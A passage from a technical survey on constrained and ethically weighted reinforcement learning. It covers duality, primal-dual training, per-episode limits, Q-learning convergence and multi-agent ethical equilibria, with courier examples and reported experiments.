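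The proof counts positive entries at a corner of the feasible region, where a linear programme always has an optimum. Suppose such a corner $x$ visits $m$ states and has more than $m+k$ positive entries. A change to those entries must preserve the $m$ flow equations of the visited states and at most $k$ limits. The flow equations of unvisited states contain none of these entries. Since there are more unknowns than equations, some non-zero change preserves them all, and a small enough step in either direction keeps every entry positive. Then $x$ lies between two feasible points, so it cannot be a corner. A corner therefore has at most $m+k$ positive entries. Each visited state has at least one, so there are at most $k$ extra actions.

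*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves the same bound for countably many states and compact action sets. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages if every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class of states.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* notes that an agent that randomises in only one state may still randomise infinitely many times, because it can do so on every return to that state. The paper therefore also constructs optimal policies that randomise, along any trajectory, at most as many times as there are constraints. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* obtains optimal policies that stop randomising after some step, even with several discount factors. This result applies when a designer wants to discount penalties at 0.99 and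 the task at 0.9, which an ordinary weighted MDP could not handle.

The agent can also randomise just once, at the start. An optimal corner lies on a face of the original occupancy polytope with at most $k$ dimensions, so it is a mixture of at most $k+1$ deterministic policies. The agent picks one of these at random and keeps to it. The expected values are the same as if it had randomised along the way, but individual runs can look very different. If a courier uses the lane with probability 0.3 on each ride, her violations are spread over the year, but if she decides once on New Year's Day, there is a 30 per cent chance that she will violate the norm on every ride of the year.

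### Deterministic policies and different starts

A designer may want a deterministic policy, because a deterministic agent is easier to audit and treats like cases alike. But finding the best deterministic policy within a budget can be far harder than finding the best randomised one. Suppose the courier passes three junctions. The shortcuts there gain 9, 7 and 7 on the task and have expected penalties of 6, 5 and 5, all measured from the start, and her budget is 10. If she may randomise, she always takes the first shortcut, which gains most per unit of penalty, and takes the second with probability 0.8, for a total gain of 14.6. Without randomising, she does best by taking only the second and third shortcuts, for a gain of 14. Rounding the randomised solution does not produce this policy, because the randomised solution always takes the first shortcut.

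With $n$ junctions, this is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In 2000, Feinberg proved hardness differently, by encoding the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once.

The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best for every starting distribution, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares constrained problems with this case. Suppose a dispatcher sends the courier to the old town or the harbour with equal probability. Using the lane gains 10 in the old town and 4 at the harbour. The penalty is 1 in either place, and the budget is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the best policy always uses the lane in the old town and never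 at the harbour. If the courier always starts in the old town, she may use the lane there only half the time.

The first policy is odd because the courier is certain to violate the norm once she is in the old town, and the policy stays within the budget only because of what she would have done at the harbour. Haviv raised this objection in 1996 to limits on long-run averages, and showed that the only optimal policy can break Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits that apply to each run separately avoid the problem.

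### Why no weight gives the right policy

For full compliance, any weight above a finite threshold was enough. With a budget, there may be no suitable weight at all. Suppose that on each ride the courier can take a lane, which earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, or a road, which earns 0 and incurs none. Her budget is 0.3 per ride. If she takes the lane with probability $p$, her task value and her expected penalty are both $p$, so the best policy has $p=0.3$. At ethical weight $w$, her score is

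$$p-wp=(1-w)\,p.$$

She always takes the lane when $w<1$ and never takes it when $w>1$. At $w=1$, every policy scores 0, so the right policy, $p=0.3$, is optimal, but so are the policies that always or never violate the norm.

This policy is optimal at some weight, but only in a tie with others, whereas the policies in concave regions that Vamplew and colleagues describe are not optimal at any weight. Changing the reward cannot make this policy the only optimal one, just as no reward could do so for a fair coin toss. A weight can single out the best policy only when the budget equals the expected penalty of a corner, such as 0 or 1 in this example.

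### What duality recovers

The standard method for constrained problems treats the weight as a price and searches for the right one. For a single limit $d$, the Lagrangian dual function gives the best score at price $w$, with a refund for the permitted amount:

$$D(w)=\max_\pi\big[V_0^\pi-w\,(C^\pi-d)\big].$$

For any policy that meets the limit, the term in $w$ is zero or positive, so $D(w)$ is at least the best task value within the budget. The *duality gap* is the difference between the smallest $D(w)$ and that best value. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within every limit. For finite MDPs, this follows from the linear programme.

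In the courier's case, $D(w)$ equals $1-0.7w$ up to $w=1$ and $0.3w$ from there on. Its minimum, reached at $w=1$, is 0.3, the task value of the best policy. The method therefore finds the right $w$ and the right value, but it does not find the best policy, because every policy ties at $w=1$.

A designer who has a model of the process can meet the budget $d$ exactly by mixing two policies that are optimal at the final Lagrange multiplier, one with an expected penalty $C_1$ below $d$ and another with an expected penalty $C_2$ above it. The designer uses the second policy with probability $(d-C_1)/(C_2-C_1)$ and the first otherwise. In the courier example, this probability is 0.3.

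If some policy $\pi_0$ stays below the budget by $\delta$, then the Lagrange multiplier that minimises the dual is at most $(V_0^*-V_0^{\pi_0})/\delta$, where $V_0^*$ is the best task value within the budget. The courier who never takes the lane has $\delta=0.3$ and a task value 0.3 below $V_0^*$, so the multiplier is at most 1, and in this example it is exactly 1.

### Adjusting the price during training

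When the price is unknown, a *primal-dual* method learns it together with the policy. After each round of training, it raises the price if the agent exceeded the budget and lowers it otherwise:

$$w\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;w+\eta\,(C-d)\big).$$

Suppose $\eta=0.1$, the price starts at 0, and the courier finds a best policy for the current price in every round. She takes the lane in the first 15 rounds, and the price rises by 0.07 each time, to 1.05. Then she stops, and the price falls by 0.03 per round until it drops below 1, when she starts again. If she stays off the lane in a tie, the process settles into a ten-round cycle, and she takes the lane in three of those rounds. No round produces the right policy, so stopping the training leaves her with a policy that either always violates the norm or never does.

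The average penalty over rounds, however, is close to the limit of 0.3. Adding up the price updates shows that it is $0.3+w_T/(0.1\,T)$ after $T$ rounds, or 0.31 after a thousand. To achieve this average, the designer can store the policies from all rounds and let the agent draw one at random for each episode. Averaging the policies state by state does not work in general. The resulting agent has the same drawback as the courier who decides on New Year's Day, because it follows one policy for the whole episode, and that policy may be the one that always violates the norm.

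Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the penalty for a violation (the Lagrange multiplier) part of the state. The agent learns how to act at each penalty level, and the penalty keeps changing during operation. The courier would then take the lane on three rides out of every ten, without choosing at random. This method suits limits on long-run averages but is less useful for short tasks, because a courier whose penalty started at 0 would take the lane on her first 15 rides.

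*Last-iterate* methods change the objective so that the final policy is itself close to optimal. A common change is to add a small reward for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The courier then has exactly one best policy at each price,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(w-1)/\tau}},$$

which varies smoothly with $w$ instead of jumping from 1 to 0. At $\tau=0.1$, the price settles at about 1.085 and $p$ at 0.3, and near the end each round removes about a fifth of the remaining error. In larger problems, the change costs at most $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in task value. It also makes the agent randomise in every state, although a single budget requires randomness in at most one. An action that the agent should never take therefore keeps a small probability, unless the designer removes it beforehand.

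Training with neural networks often includes such an entropy term anyway. In their 2026 experiments, Singh and colleagues trained agents with an adaptive price and a small entropy bonus, and evaluated them without averaging over rounds. The limit was an average of 0.5 violations per episode, and the published figures imply that the agents averaged about 0.5. So a trained policy can meet an average limit in practice, even though the basic price update does not guarantee it.

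### A limit on the average or on each episode

All the limits so far apply to an average over runs. Multi-objective learning distinguishes two ways of scoring a policy with a utility function $u$ and a vector of returns $\mathbf G$. The average criterion (scalarised expected returns) is $u(\mathbb E[\mathbf G])$, and the per-episode criterion (expected scalarised returns) is $\mathbb E[u(\mathbf G)]$. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains that the two agree when $u$ is linear but may have different optimal policies when it is not. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the average criterion when only the average outcome over many episodes matters, and the per-episode criterion when each outcome matters in itself. For example, the average criterion might suit noise from a delivery depot, and the per-episode criterion might suit injuries to pedestrians.

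An average limit gives only a weak guarantee about individual episodes. If the average number of violations is at most $d$, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $d/m$ of episodes can have $m$ or more. An average of 0.5 therefore allows a quarter of all episodes to have two violations. To guarantee a share of at most one per cent using the average alone, the designer would have to set the limit at 0.02, which rules out nearly all violations.

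A limit on each episode is easier to handle in one respect, because it can be turned into a norm to obey in full in a larger MDP. Suppose an episode consists of ten rides with at most three violations. We can add a counter of past violations to the state and penalise only the step from three to four. The existence results then apply, the policy doesn't need to randomise, and a large enough penalty weight enforces the limit whenever compliance is possible. The courier takes the lane three times and the road seven times, which gives the same average of 0.3 violations per ride that no weight could produce without the counter.

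More general per-episode scores require more memory. Peng, Tian and Fain derive a version of the Bellman equation that includes the time and the reward accumulated so far, and use it to approximate the best policy for smooth scores. *Shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that guide learning, leave the optimal policy unchanged under certain conditions. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that this may no longer hold when a non-linear utility applies to the combined reward.

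A per-episode limit can also reduce task value. Suppose the courier has ten illegal shortcuts, worth 1 each, on the one shift in ten when there are roadworks, and none on other shifts. Under an average limit of one violation per shift, she can take all ten, for an average gain of 1 per shift. If she is limited to one violation in any single shift, the average gain falls to 0.1.

### Testing the difference in Craftax

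Singh and colleagues compared four training methods in Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers resources and builds tools. They set up three dilemmas. In *No Killing*, harmless animals are easy food, but killing one is a violation, and the agent can farm instead. In *Sustainability*, each unit of wood collected beyond the eighth is a violation. In *Proportional Force*, the agent must not kill hostile creatures that are more than five tiles away.

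The four methods were fixed penalties, some of which ended the episode, a sweep over linear weights, an adaptive price and a per-episode score. With $v$ violations, a game score of $R$ and a budget of $k$, the per-episode score is

$$u=\sigma\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-v,$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The factor in front of $R$ is almost 1 within the budget and almost 0 beyond it. At $k=1$ and $R=34$, an episode with one violation scores about 32.9 and one with two scores −1.9. At each step, the agent receives the change in $u$ since the previous step, and these changes add up to $u$ for the whole episode. It also observes the game reward and penalties accumulated so far, which it needs in order to know how much of its budget is left.

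The study consisted of 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. The table compares agents on No Killing with similar average game scores, each evaluated on about 2,400 episodes.

| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, budget 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive price, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% |
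| Linear weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% |

The paper's two tables give different figures for the share of episodes in which the per-episode agent in the third column committed a violation, 48 per cent in one and 56 per cent in the other. The 48 is probably a misplaced entry, because 56 fits the published standard deviation slightly better and 48 is also the figure for the adaptive-price agent, where it fits that agent's average limit of 0.5. If so, the per-episode agent committed a violation in more episodes than the adaptive-price agent did, but was better at stopping after the first one.

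When Singh and colleagues plotted average game score against average violations, all four methods reached the same frontier. This is because both averages are linear in the occupancy measure, so no training objective can get beyond the boundary that linear weights trace. A per-episode limit can still lower the average score, as the roadworks example shows, but in No Killing the loss was small. The unconstrained agent scored about 37, and the per-episode and adaptive-price agents scored 2.9 and 2.7 points less, respectively.

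The extra observation might have explained the result, so they also gave it to agents trained on a linear weight. These agents' worst episodes were still about as bad as those of ordinary linear agents with similar scores. The theory predicts this, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum has no use for a record of past violations.

The evidence for an advantage over the adaptive penalty is weaker than the evidence for one over linear weights. On No Killing, the two methods differ by less than one episode in a hundred, and the error estimate comes from three seeds. The gap was much wider on Sustainability, where 10 per cent of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55 per cent under the adaptive penalty. However, one seed collapsed, and the penalty for a permitted violation was close to the gain from it, so the agents had little reason to commit the violations they were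 allowed. Proportional Force did not test the methods, since even the unconstrained agent almost never broke the norm.

The per-episode agents did not benefit from larger budgets, scoring 34.15, 34.00 and 33.24 with 1, 2 and 4 permitted violations. An agent with a budget of 4 could have done better on its own training objective by copying one with a budget of 1, so the decline points to imperfect training or noise between seeds. Discounting may also contribute, because the changes in $u$ add up exactly only at $\gamma=1$, and the main runs used 0.99. In the comparison runs, the choice of $\gamma$ shifted the game score by up to 3 or 4 points.

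They also tried learning the utility from pairs of episodes they had labelled with their own rule. For Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, and the learned utility ranked three violations above one. A learned budget is therefore unreliable for amounts of violation absent from its training data.

### When a non-linear utility has a best policy

A limit on average violation can be expressed as a non-linear utility that equals a policy's task value within the limit and minus infinity beyond it. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) examines which utilities guarantee a best policy in every finite MDP under the average criterion.

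For a single starting state, a best policy exists if the utility is continuous, because the achievable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on such a set. Continuity is not necessary. A limit on violation makes the utility discontinuous, but a best policy still exists because policies that reach the limit exactly are allowed.

The direction of the jump matters. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility

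$$u(x,y)=\frac x2+y+\mathbf 1[x>0].$$

The utility mainly favours $y$, but adds a bonus of 1 if $x>0$. Taking the first action with probability $p>0$ scores $2-p/2$, which approaches 2 as $p$ shrinks. At $p=0$ the bonus disappears and the score is 1. So no policy is best, even though the utility increases in both objectives. A designer can avoid this by requiring a definite minimum, such as $x\ge0.01$.

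A stationary policy that is best from every state is much harder to guarantee. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that one exists, and can be deterministic, if the utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum plus a constant. Such a utility ranks policies as the weighted sum does, so in practice the theorem covers little beyond linear scalarisation.

A smooth utility function does not guarantee that an agent will keep to its original plan. In their counterexample, an agent collects (1, 0) in one state, then moves to a second state, where it chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility is $\sqrt{x^2+1}+y/20$. Measured from the first state, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with utilities of about 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent should choose (3, 1). Measured from the second state, the utilities are about 3.24 and 3.21, so it should choose (2, 20). An agent that plans at the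 start and again on arrival therefore changes its mind, although it has learned nothing new.

Rodriguez-Soto (2026) states that no policy at all is optimal from both states, but the proof covers only policies without memory. An agent that remembers whether it began in the second state or reached it from the first can make the right choice in either case.

A weighted sum with a large enough weight has the same best policies as a lexicographic order. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that for any complete and transitive preference with a best value in each state, some utility has the same best policies as the preference. Their proof constructs a utility that gives positive scores to those best values and zero to all others. A designer would have to know the best values before writing down such a utility, so the theorem establishes that one exists but doesn't provide a way to train an agent.

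For the per-episode criterion, Rodriguez-Soto claims that a continuous utility always has a stationary optimal policy if stationary policies can produce every return that other policies can. The claim fails even when that assumption holds. Suppose the courier faces the same choice on every ride, scoring 1 for the lane and 0 for the road, with $\gamma=0.9$. Her utility is $1-|G-1|$, where $G$ is her discounted total, so it is highest when $G=1$. She reaches that maximum by taking the lane on the first ride and never again. A stationary policy that always takes the lane has a total of 10, and one that never does has a total of 0. Any stationary policy that mixes the two makes the total vary, so its average utility is less than 1.

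An optimal policy exists here and for every other continuous utility with discounting, as long as the agent may use memory. Some sequence of policies has scores that approach the best possible score, and it has a subsequence whose action probabilities converge after every finite history. These limits define a policy. Because distant rewards barely affect the total, the subsequence's scores converge to this policy's score, which is therefore the best possible.

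## What Q-learning on the weighted reward converges to

A sufficient ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal, but applying this result to a learning agent also requires a proof that its algorithm finds an optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present their weight theorem as a guarantee that the agent will learn to behave ethically, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. Neither claim follows from the theorem alone. A proof that the algorithm finds an optimal policy exists for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

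### The guarantee, premise by premise

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the rewards $r_0$, $r_N$ and $r_E$, and arrives in $s'$. Q-learning then moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r_0+w(r_N+r_E)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action-values with probability 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$ for each pair must satisfy

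$$\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n\alpha_n^2<\infty.$$

The choice $\alpha_n=1/n$ meets both conditions. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the agent may visit the pairs in any manner, as long as it keeps visiting every pair.

Combining this with the weight theorem gives the full guarantee. *Suppose that a finite discounted MDP has an ethical policy, that $w>w^*$, and that Q-learning on the reward $R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$ meets the two conditions above. Then, with probability 1, there is a time after which every greedy policy is ethical-optimal.*

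To prove it, let $g$ be the smallest nonzero gap, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of another action under the weighted reward. Once every estimate is less than $g/2$ from its true value, no suboptimal action can have the highest estimate. From then on, the greedy policy takes only optimal actions, so it is optimal for the weighted reward and therefore ethical-optimal. (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also derives the greedy policy's optimality in the limit from the convergence of the estimates.) The greedy policy may keep switching between tied actions, but it remains ethical-optimal because the weight theorem covers every optimal policy.

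At $w=1.2$, for example, the courier's value for clearing the branch is 1.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2, against 10 for riding past it. At the depot, the long road is worth 9.18 and the shortcut 7.6. The smallest gap is 0.2, so her greedy policy is right once the errors in her value estimates are all below 0.1. At $w=1.01$, the gap at the branch is only 0.01, so the errors must be below 0.005. In both cases her greedy policy becomes right after finitely many rides, but she can't tell when that has happened.

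### Why the estimates converge

The rewards are bounded and every update averages an old estimate with a new target, so the estimates stay bounded. Suppose that, from some time on, no estimate is off by more than $D$. The target of an update then differs from the true value $Q^*(s,a)$ by the sum of two errors. The estimates at the next state contribute an error of at most $\gamma D$, and the random sampling of the reward and next state contributes an error with mean zero.

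The estimate for $(s,a)$ is a weighted average of its starting value and all these targets. The weight on the starting value shrinks to zero because the step sizes add up to infinity, and the random errors average out because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. This leaves an error of at most $\gamma D$ in the limit. There are finitely many pairs, so after a finite time every error is below $(1+\gamma)D/2$, which is less than $D$. Repeating the argument from this smaller bound drives the errors to zero.

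A constant step size fails the second condition. On the shortcut at $w=1.2$, the courier receives 10 when the lane is empty and 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 when it is not. With $\alpha=0.05$, her estimate keeps fluctuating around 7.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.38. The gap at the depot is large enough here to make wrong choices rare, but they would be more common with a smaller gap.

### Violations during training

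The guarantee concerns the greedy policy in the limit, so it doesn't restrict what the agent does while it learns. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones.

How fast the violations accumulate depends on how the agent explores. If the courier picks a road at random on one ride in ten, she takes the shortcut on at least 5 per cent of her rides and meets pedestrians on half of those, for about 250 violations in 10,000 rides. Suppose instead that she picks at random with probability $1/n$ on her $n$th ride. These probabilities add up to infinity, so she still tries the shortcut infinitely often, but exploration causes only about 2.4 violations in the first 10,000 rides and 3.6 in the first million. The share of rides with a violation tends to zero, although the total keeps growing. But she bases her estimate for the shortcut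 on about five exploratory rides in the first 10,000, so she may take a long time to correct the estimate if it is wrong.

Q-learning can separate exploring from learning in this way because it is *off-policy*, meaning that its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy they are following, including its exploration. Singh et al. (not the team behind the Craftax experiments) point out that a convergence proof for these algorithms must therefore specify more about how the agent explores.

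To try every action in every state infinitely often, the agent must also always be able to return to each state. A simulator can restart after each episode, but a courier who injures someone on a real street can't return to the state before the accident. There are therefore both ethical and mathematical reasons to train in simulation. A designer who already knows which actions are forbidden can delete them before training, using the same look-ahead as in the test for violation-free policies. The convergence theorem then applies to the smaller MDP.

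### How unethical a nearly optimal policy can be

Training always stops after finitely many steps, so it matters what a nearly optimal policy can do. Suppose that the weighted value of a policy $\pi$ from the start is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Then, for $w>w^*$,

$$G^*-G^\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon}{w-w^*}.$$

For the proof, note that an ethical-optimal policy is still among the best at $w^*$ itself, even though others may tie with it. No policy therefore scores higher there, which means that

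$$V_0^\pi-V_0^*\le w^*(G^*-G^\pi).$$

At weight $w$, the shortfall of $\pi$ in weighted value is then

$$w(G^*-G^\pi)-(V_0^\pi-V_0^*)\ge(w-w^*)(G^*-G^\pi).$$

The left-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, so dividing by $w-w^*$ gives the bound. The bound also holds for randomised policies, since all these values are linear in the occupancy measure. No better bound of this form is possible, because the two sides are equal for the courier who rides past the branch, who has a weighted shortfall of $0.9(w-1)$ and an ethical shortfall of 0.9.

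The same inequality limits the other losses. The task value of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of an ethical-optimal policy. Because some policy maximises both $V_N$ and $V_E$, the ethical shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls in $V_N$ and $V_E$. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the bound applies to each separately, and a nearly optimal agent cannot offset violations with praiseworthy acts.

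In the Public Civility Game, where the threshold is 0.7, the choice of weight makes a large difference:

| Weight | Ethical policy | Regimented policy | Lead | Largest ethical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.294 | 2.27 | 0.024 | 100ε |
| 1 | 2.99 | 2.27 | 0.72 | 3.3ε |
| 2 | 5.39 | 2.27 | 3.12 | 0.77ε |

The lead of the ethical policy is 130 times larger at a weight of 2 than at 0.71. Suppose a learner's estimates are all within $\delta$ of the true action-values. Each greedy action then loses at most $2\delta$, and by the loss identity the whole policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta=0.01$ and the game's discount factor of 0.7, this bound is about 0.067. At a weight of 0.71, the agent may still leave the garbage, because doing so loses only 0.024. At a weight of 2, its ethical loss is at most 0.051, far less than the 2.4 it would lose by not using the bin.

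Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' agent still found the ethical policy at a weight of 0.71, but the game is tiny and has no randomness, so an agent can estimate action values almost exactly. A designer cannot count on the same margin of 0.01 in a noisier environment.

### What a large weight costs

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* recommends the smallest sufficient weight, so as to interfere with learning as little as possible. Whether this is better than a very large weight, which would widen the lead, depends on what the agent has trouble telling apart.

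A larger weight makes the reward noisier, but it also increases the difference in average reward between ethical and unethical actions. At a weight of 500, the courier needed about 2,500 rides to distinguish the safe road from the shortcut, which has a one-in-a-hundred risk of a violation. At a weight of 5,000, the standard deviation is ten times as large, about 500, but the difference between the two averages grows from 1 to 46, so about 117 rides are enough. Raising the weight further helps little, because the courier always needs at least 99 rides.

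Too large a weight may leave the courier ethical but slow to learn which action is better when two actions are equally ethical and differ only on the task. Suppose that two roads are worth 6 and 5, and that each carries an unavoidable one-in-a-hundred risk of the same violation. The difference between them stays at 1 whatever the weight, but the noise in her estimates grows with the weight. To bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to 0.5, she needs about $0.08w^2$ rides on each road, which is 8 rides at a weight of 10, about 800 at 100, and about 80,000 at 1,000. If neither road carried a risk, this noise would vanish.

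Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), warn that large rewards can also cause exploding gradients in neural networks, meaning updates so large that training becomes unstable. They trained five agents in a version of the apple-gathering game at ethical weights of 10 and 2.6. All five had higher task returns at 2.6, by 81 points in total, and their total ethical return was also slightly higher (37.4 against 36.7). These results fit the warning, but the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

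### A constraint that is not a reward

A designer can also leave the norm out of the reward and check it separately. Makarova and Abbas (2025) do this in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with norms such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid hazards until you reach the goal". They write the norms in probabilistic computation tree logic, a language for statements about how likely a behaviour is. The agent should follow the deterministic policy with the highest task value among those that satisfy the formula from the start state.

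Their method adapts *policy improvement*, the classical procedure that repeatedly switches to a better action in some state:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the formula, by maximising the probability it refers to.
2. For each state, compute the probability of success under the current policy.
3. In each state, keep only the actions after which that probability is at least the required threshold $\lambda$.
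4. Among these, switch to the action with the highest task value, if it improves on the current one.
5. Stop when no state changes.

The method needs the transition probabilities, so it is planning rather than learning from experience. Makarova and Abbas prove that it ends at a local optimum, where changing the action in any single state cannot improve the task value without breaking the constraint.

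Without a constraint, the Bellman equation ensures that any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing the action in one state. A constraint removes this property because the action chosen in one state affects which actions are allowed in others. For example, the courier has three shortcuts that gain 9, 7 and 7, with expected penalties of 6, 5 and 5, and a budget of 10. If she starts with only the first shortcut, adding another breaks the budget and dropping the first lowers her gain. She stays at 9, although she could gain 14 by changing her action at all three junctions at once to take the second and third shortcuts instead.

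The proof also has a gap, because the third step tests each state separately while the norm applies to the start state. Suppose a courier must deliver medicine in time with probability at least 0.5. On the way to a junction, she gets stuck and fails with probability 0.4. From the junction, one road always gets her there in time, and a better-paid road does so with probability 0.5. If she takes the first road, her overall chance of success is 0.6. The better-paid road passes the test at the junction but lowers her overall chance to 0.3. Recomputing the probability from the start state before accepting each change would fix this.

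In experiments on a four-state model, the method found the best policy under both formulas tested. On a six-state model of a robot in a grid, it stopped at a local optimum both times. Makarova and Abbas then let the method sometimes pick a permitted action at random. For the formula about hazards, the best setting reached the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs. They concede that waiting for random changes to find the best policy is little more than brute force.

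They avoid rewards because everyday norms are hard to put into numbers. For example, a home-care robot might have to serve breakfast after the shower on most days, and give medication after breakfast except on fasting days. In the deontic logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally for some utility. The problem therefore has the same two levels as ethical optimality, with a hidden ethical utility taking priority over the task. If that utility were an ordinary reward on states and actions, giving it a large enough weight would solve the problem.

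Makarova and Abbas suspect that no such reward exists in general, and an example confirms this for policies that may randomise. Suppose one route always gets the courier there in time, another does so 40 per cent of the time, and the norm requires a probability of at least 0.5. The courier may take the unreliable route up to five times in six. As with the fair coin toss, any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes it optimal to take the unreliable route every time, which breaks the norm. Under the norm, a deterministic courier can never take the unreliable route, even if it has the higher reward.

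### Several learners at once

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. When another agent is learning in the same environment, its behaviour changes over time, which alters the results of the first agent's actions. A *Markov game* models this situation. All agents act at each step, and their combined actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent again faces an ordinary MDP.

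Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, use this to extend their definitions to multiple agents. An agent's policy is *ethical* with respect to the others' policies if it maximises the agent's own $V_N$ and $V_E$ while those policies stay fixed. It is *best-ethical* if it also has the highest task value among such ethical policies. In an *ethical equilibrium*, every agent's policy is ethical with respect to the others' policies, and in a *best-ethical equilibrium*, every policy is best-ethical.

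Their theorem about weights needs a stronger assumption, called dominance, that each agent has one policy that is best-ethical *whatever* the others do. Then some finite weight makes following that policy a dominant strategy, meaning it is best against any behaviour of the others. When the others' policies are deterministic, this follows from the single-agent theorem, because each combination of their policies gives an MDP with its own threshold. There are finitely many combinations, so a weight above the largest threshold works for all of them.

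To compute a weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first find each agent's best-ethical policy, holding the others at arbitrary policies. They then fix the others at their ethical policies, compute each agent's threshold with the convex hull method, and take the largest. Because these thresholds are computed only against others who already behave ethically, the method also requires that any weight that makes the ethical policies a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone, also makes them dominant. They intend this condition for duties that a few agents can fulfil for everyone, such as rescuing a child from a pond, where the temptation to do nothing is greatest when others are already helping.

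Competition can reverse this. Suppose two couriers may each use the pedestrian lane, at a penalty of 1 before weighting. Using the lane raises a courier's task reward by 2 if the other keeps to the road, and by 5 if the other uses the lane, because a courier who then kept to the road would lose customers. The method would return a weight just above 2. At a weight of 3, both keeping to the road is an equilibrium, but so is both using the lane, and two learners could end up in either. Keeping to the road is a dominant strategy only if the weight is above 5.

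Even if every agent has a dominant policy, this does not prove that agents learning at the same time will converge, because each still learns from rewards and transitions that shift as the others change. A designer can avoid this problem by training the agents one at a time while the others follow fixed deterministic policies. Each learner then faces an ordinary MDP, so the Q-learning theorem applies. If each agent's dominant policy is strictly better than every alternative, training each agent once is enough, because its policy remains best when the others change theirs.

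### The Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on the small two-agent version of the apple-gathering game with a donation box. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and when both reach for the same apple, the more efficient one gets it. The ethical rewards for using the box are the same as in the larger game, and donating an apple also reduces the task reward by 1. When the box could hold five apples, the efficient agent needed a weight of 1.6 and the other needed 2.6, so both trained with 2.6. The table shows averages over 50 simulations. The Gini ratio is 0 when both agents end with the same number of apples and 1 when one has them all.

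| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Both agents survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward only | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The agents learned the intended behaviour, but the theorems do not explain why. The argument that the game has dominant policies is informal and mainly concerns the use of the box. Suppose both agents stand next to the same two apples. The less efficient agent should go for whichever apple the other leaves, so no single policy is best against every behaviour of the other agent.

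The training also did not meet the conditions that guarantee Q-learning converges. The step sizes never dropped below 0.05, so the sum of their squares is infinite, but the conditions require it to be finite. The states included only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, which reduced their number from more than five million to 18,432. An agent with one apple and an agent with nine were then in the same state, although the second was much closer to having enough to survive, so the Markov property fails.

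Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tried a lexicographic learner. When it put ethics first, both agents survived, but the efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When it put the task first, only the efficient agent survived. They use these results to argue for changing the reward, since a designer may not control which algorithm the agents run or how they rank their objectives. The argument is persuasive as long as the agents pursue the reward the designer gives them.

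### Larger games without the guarantee

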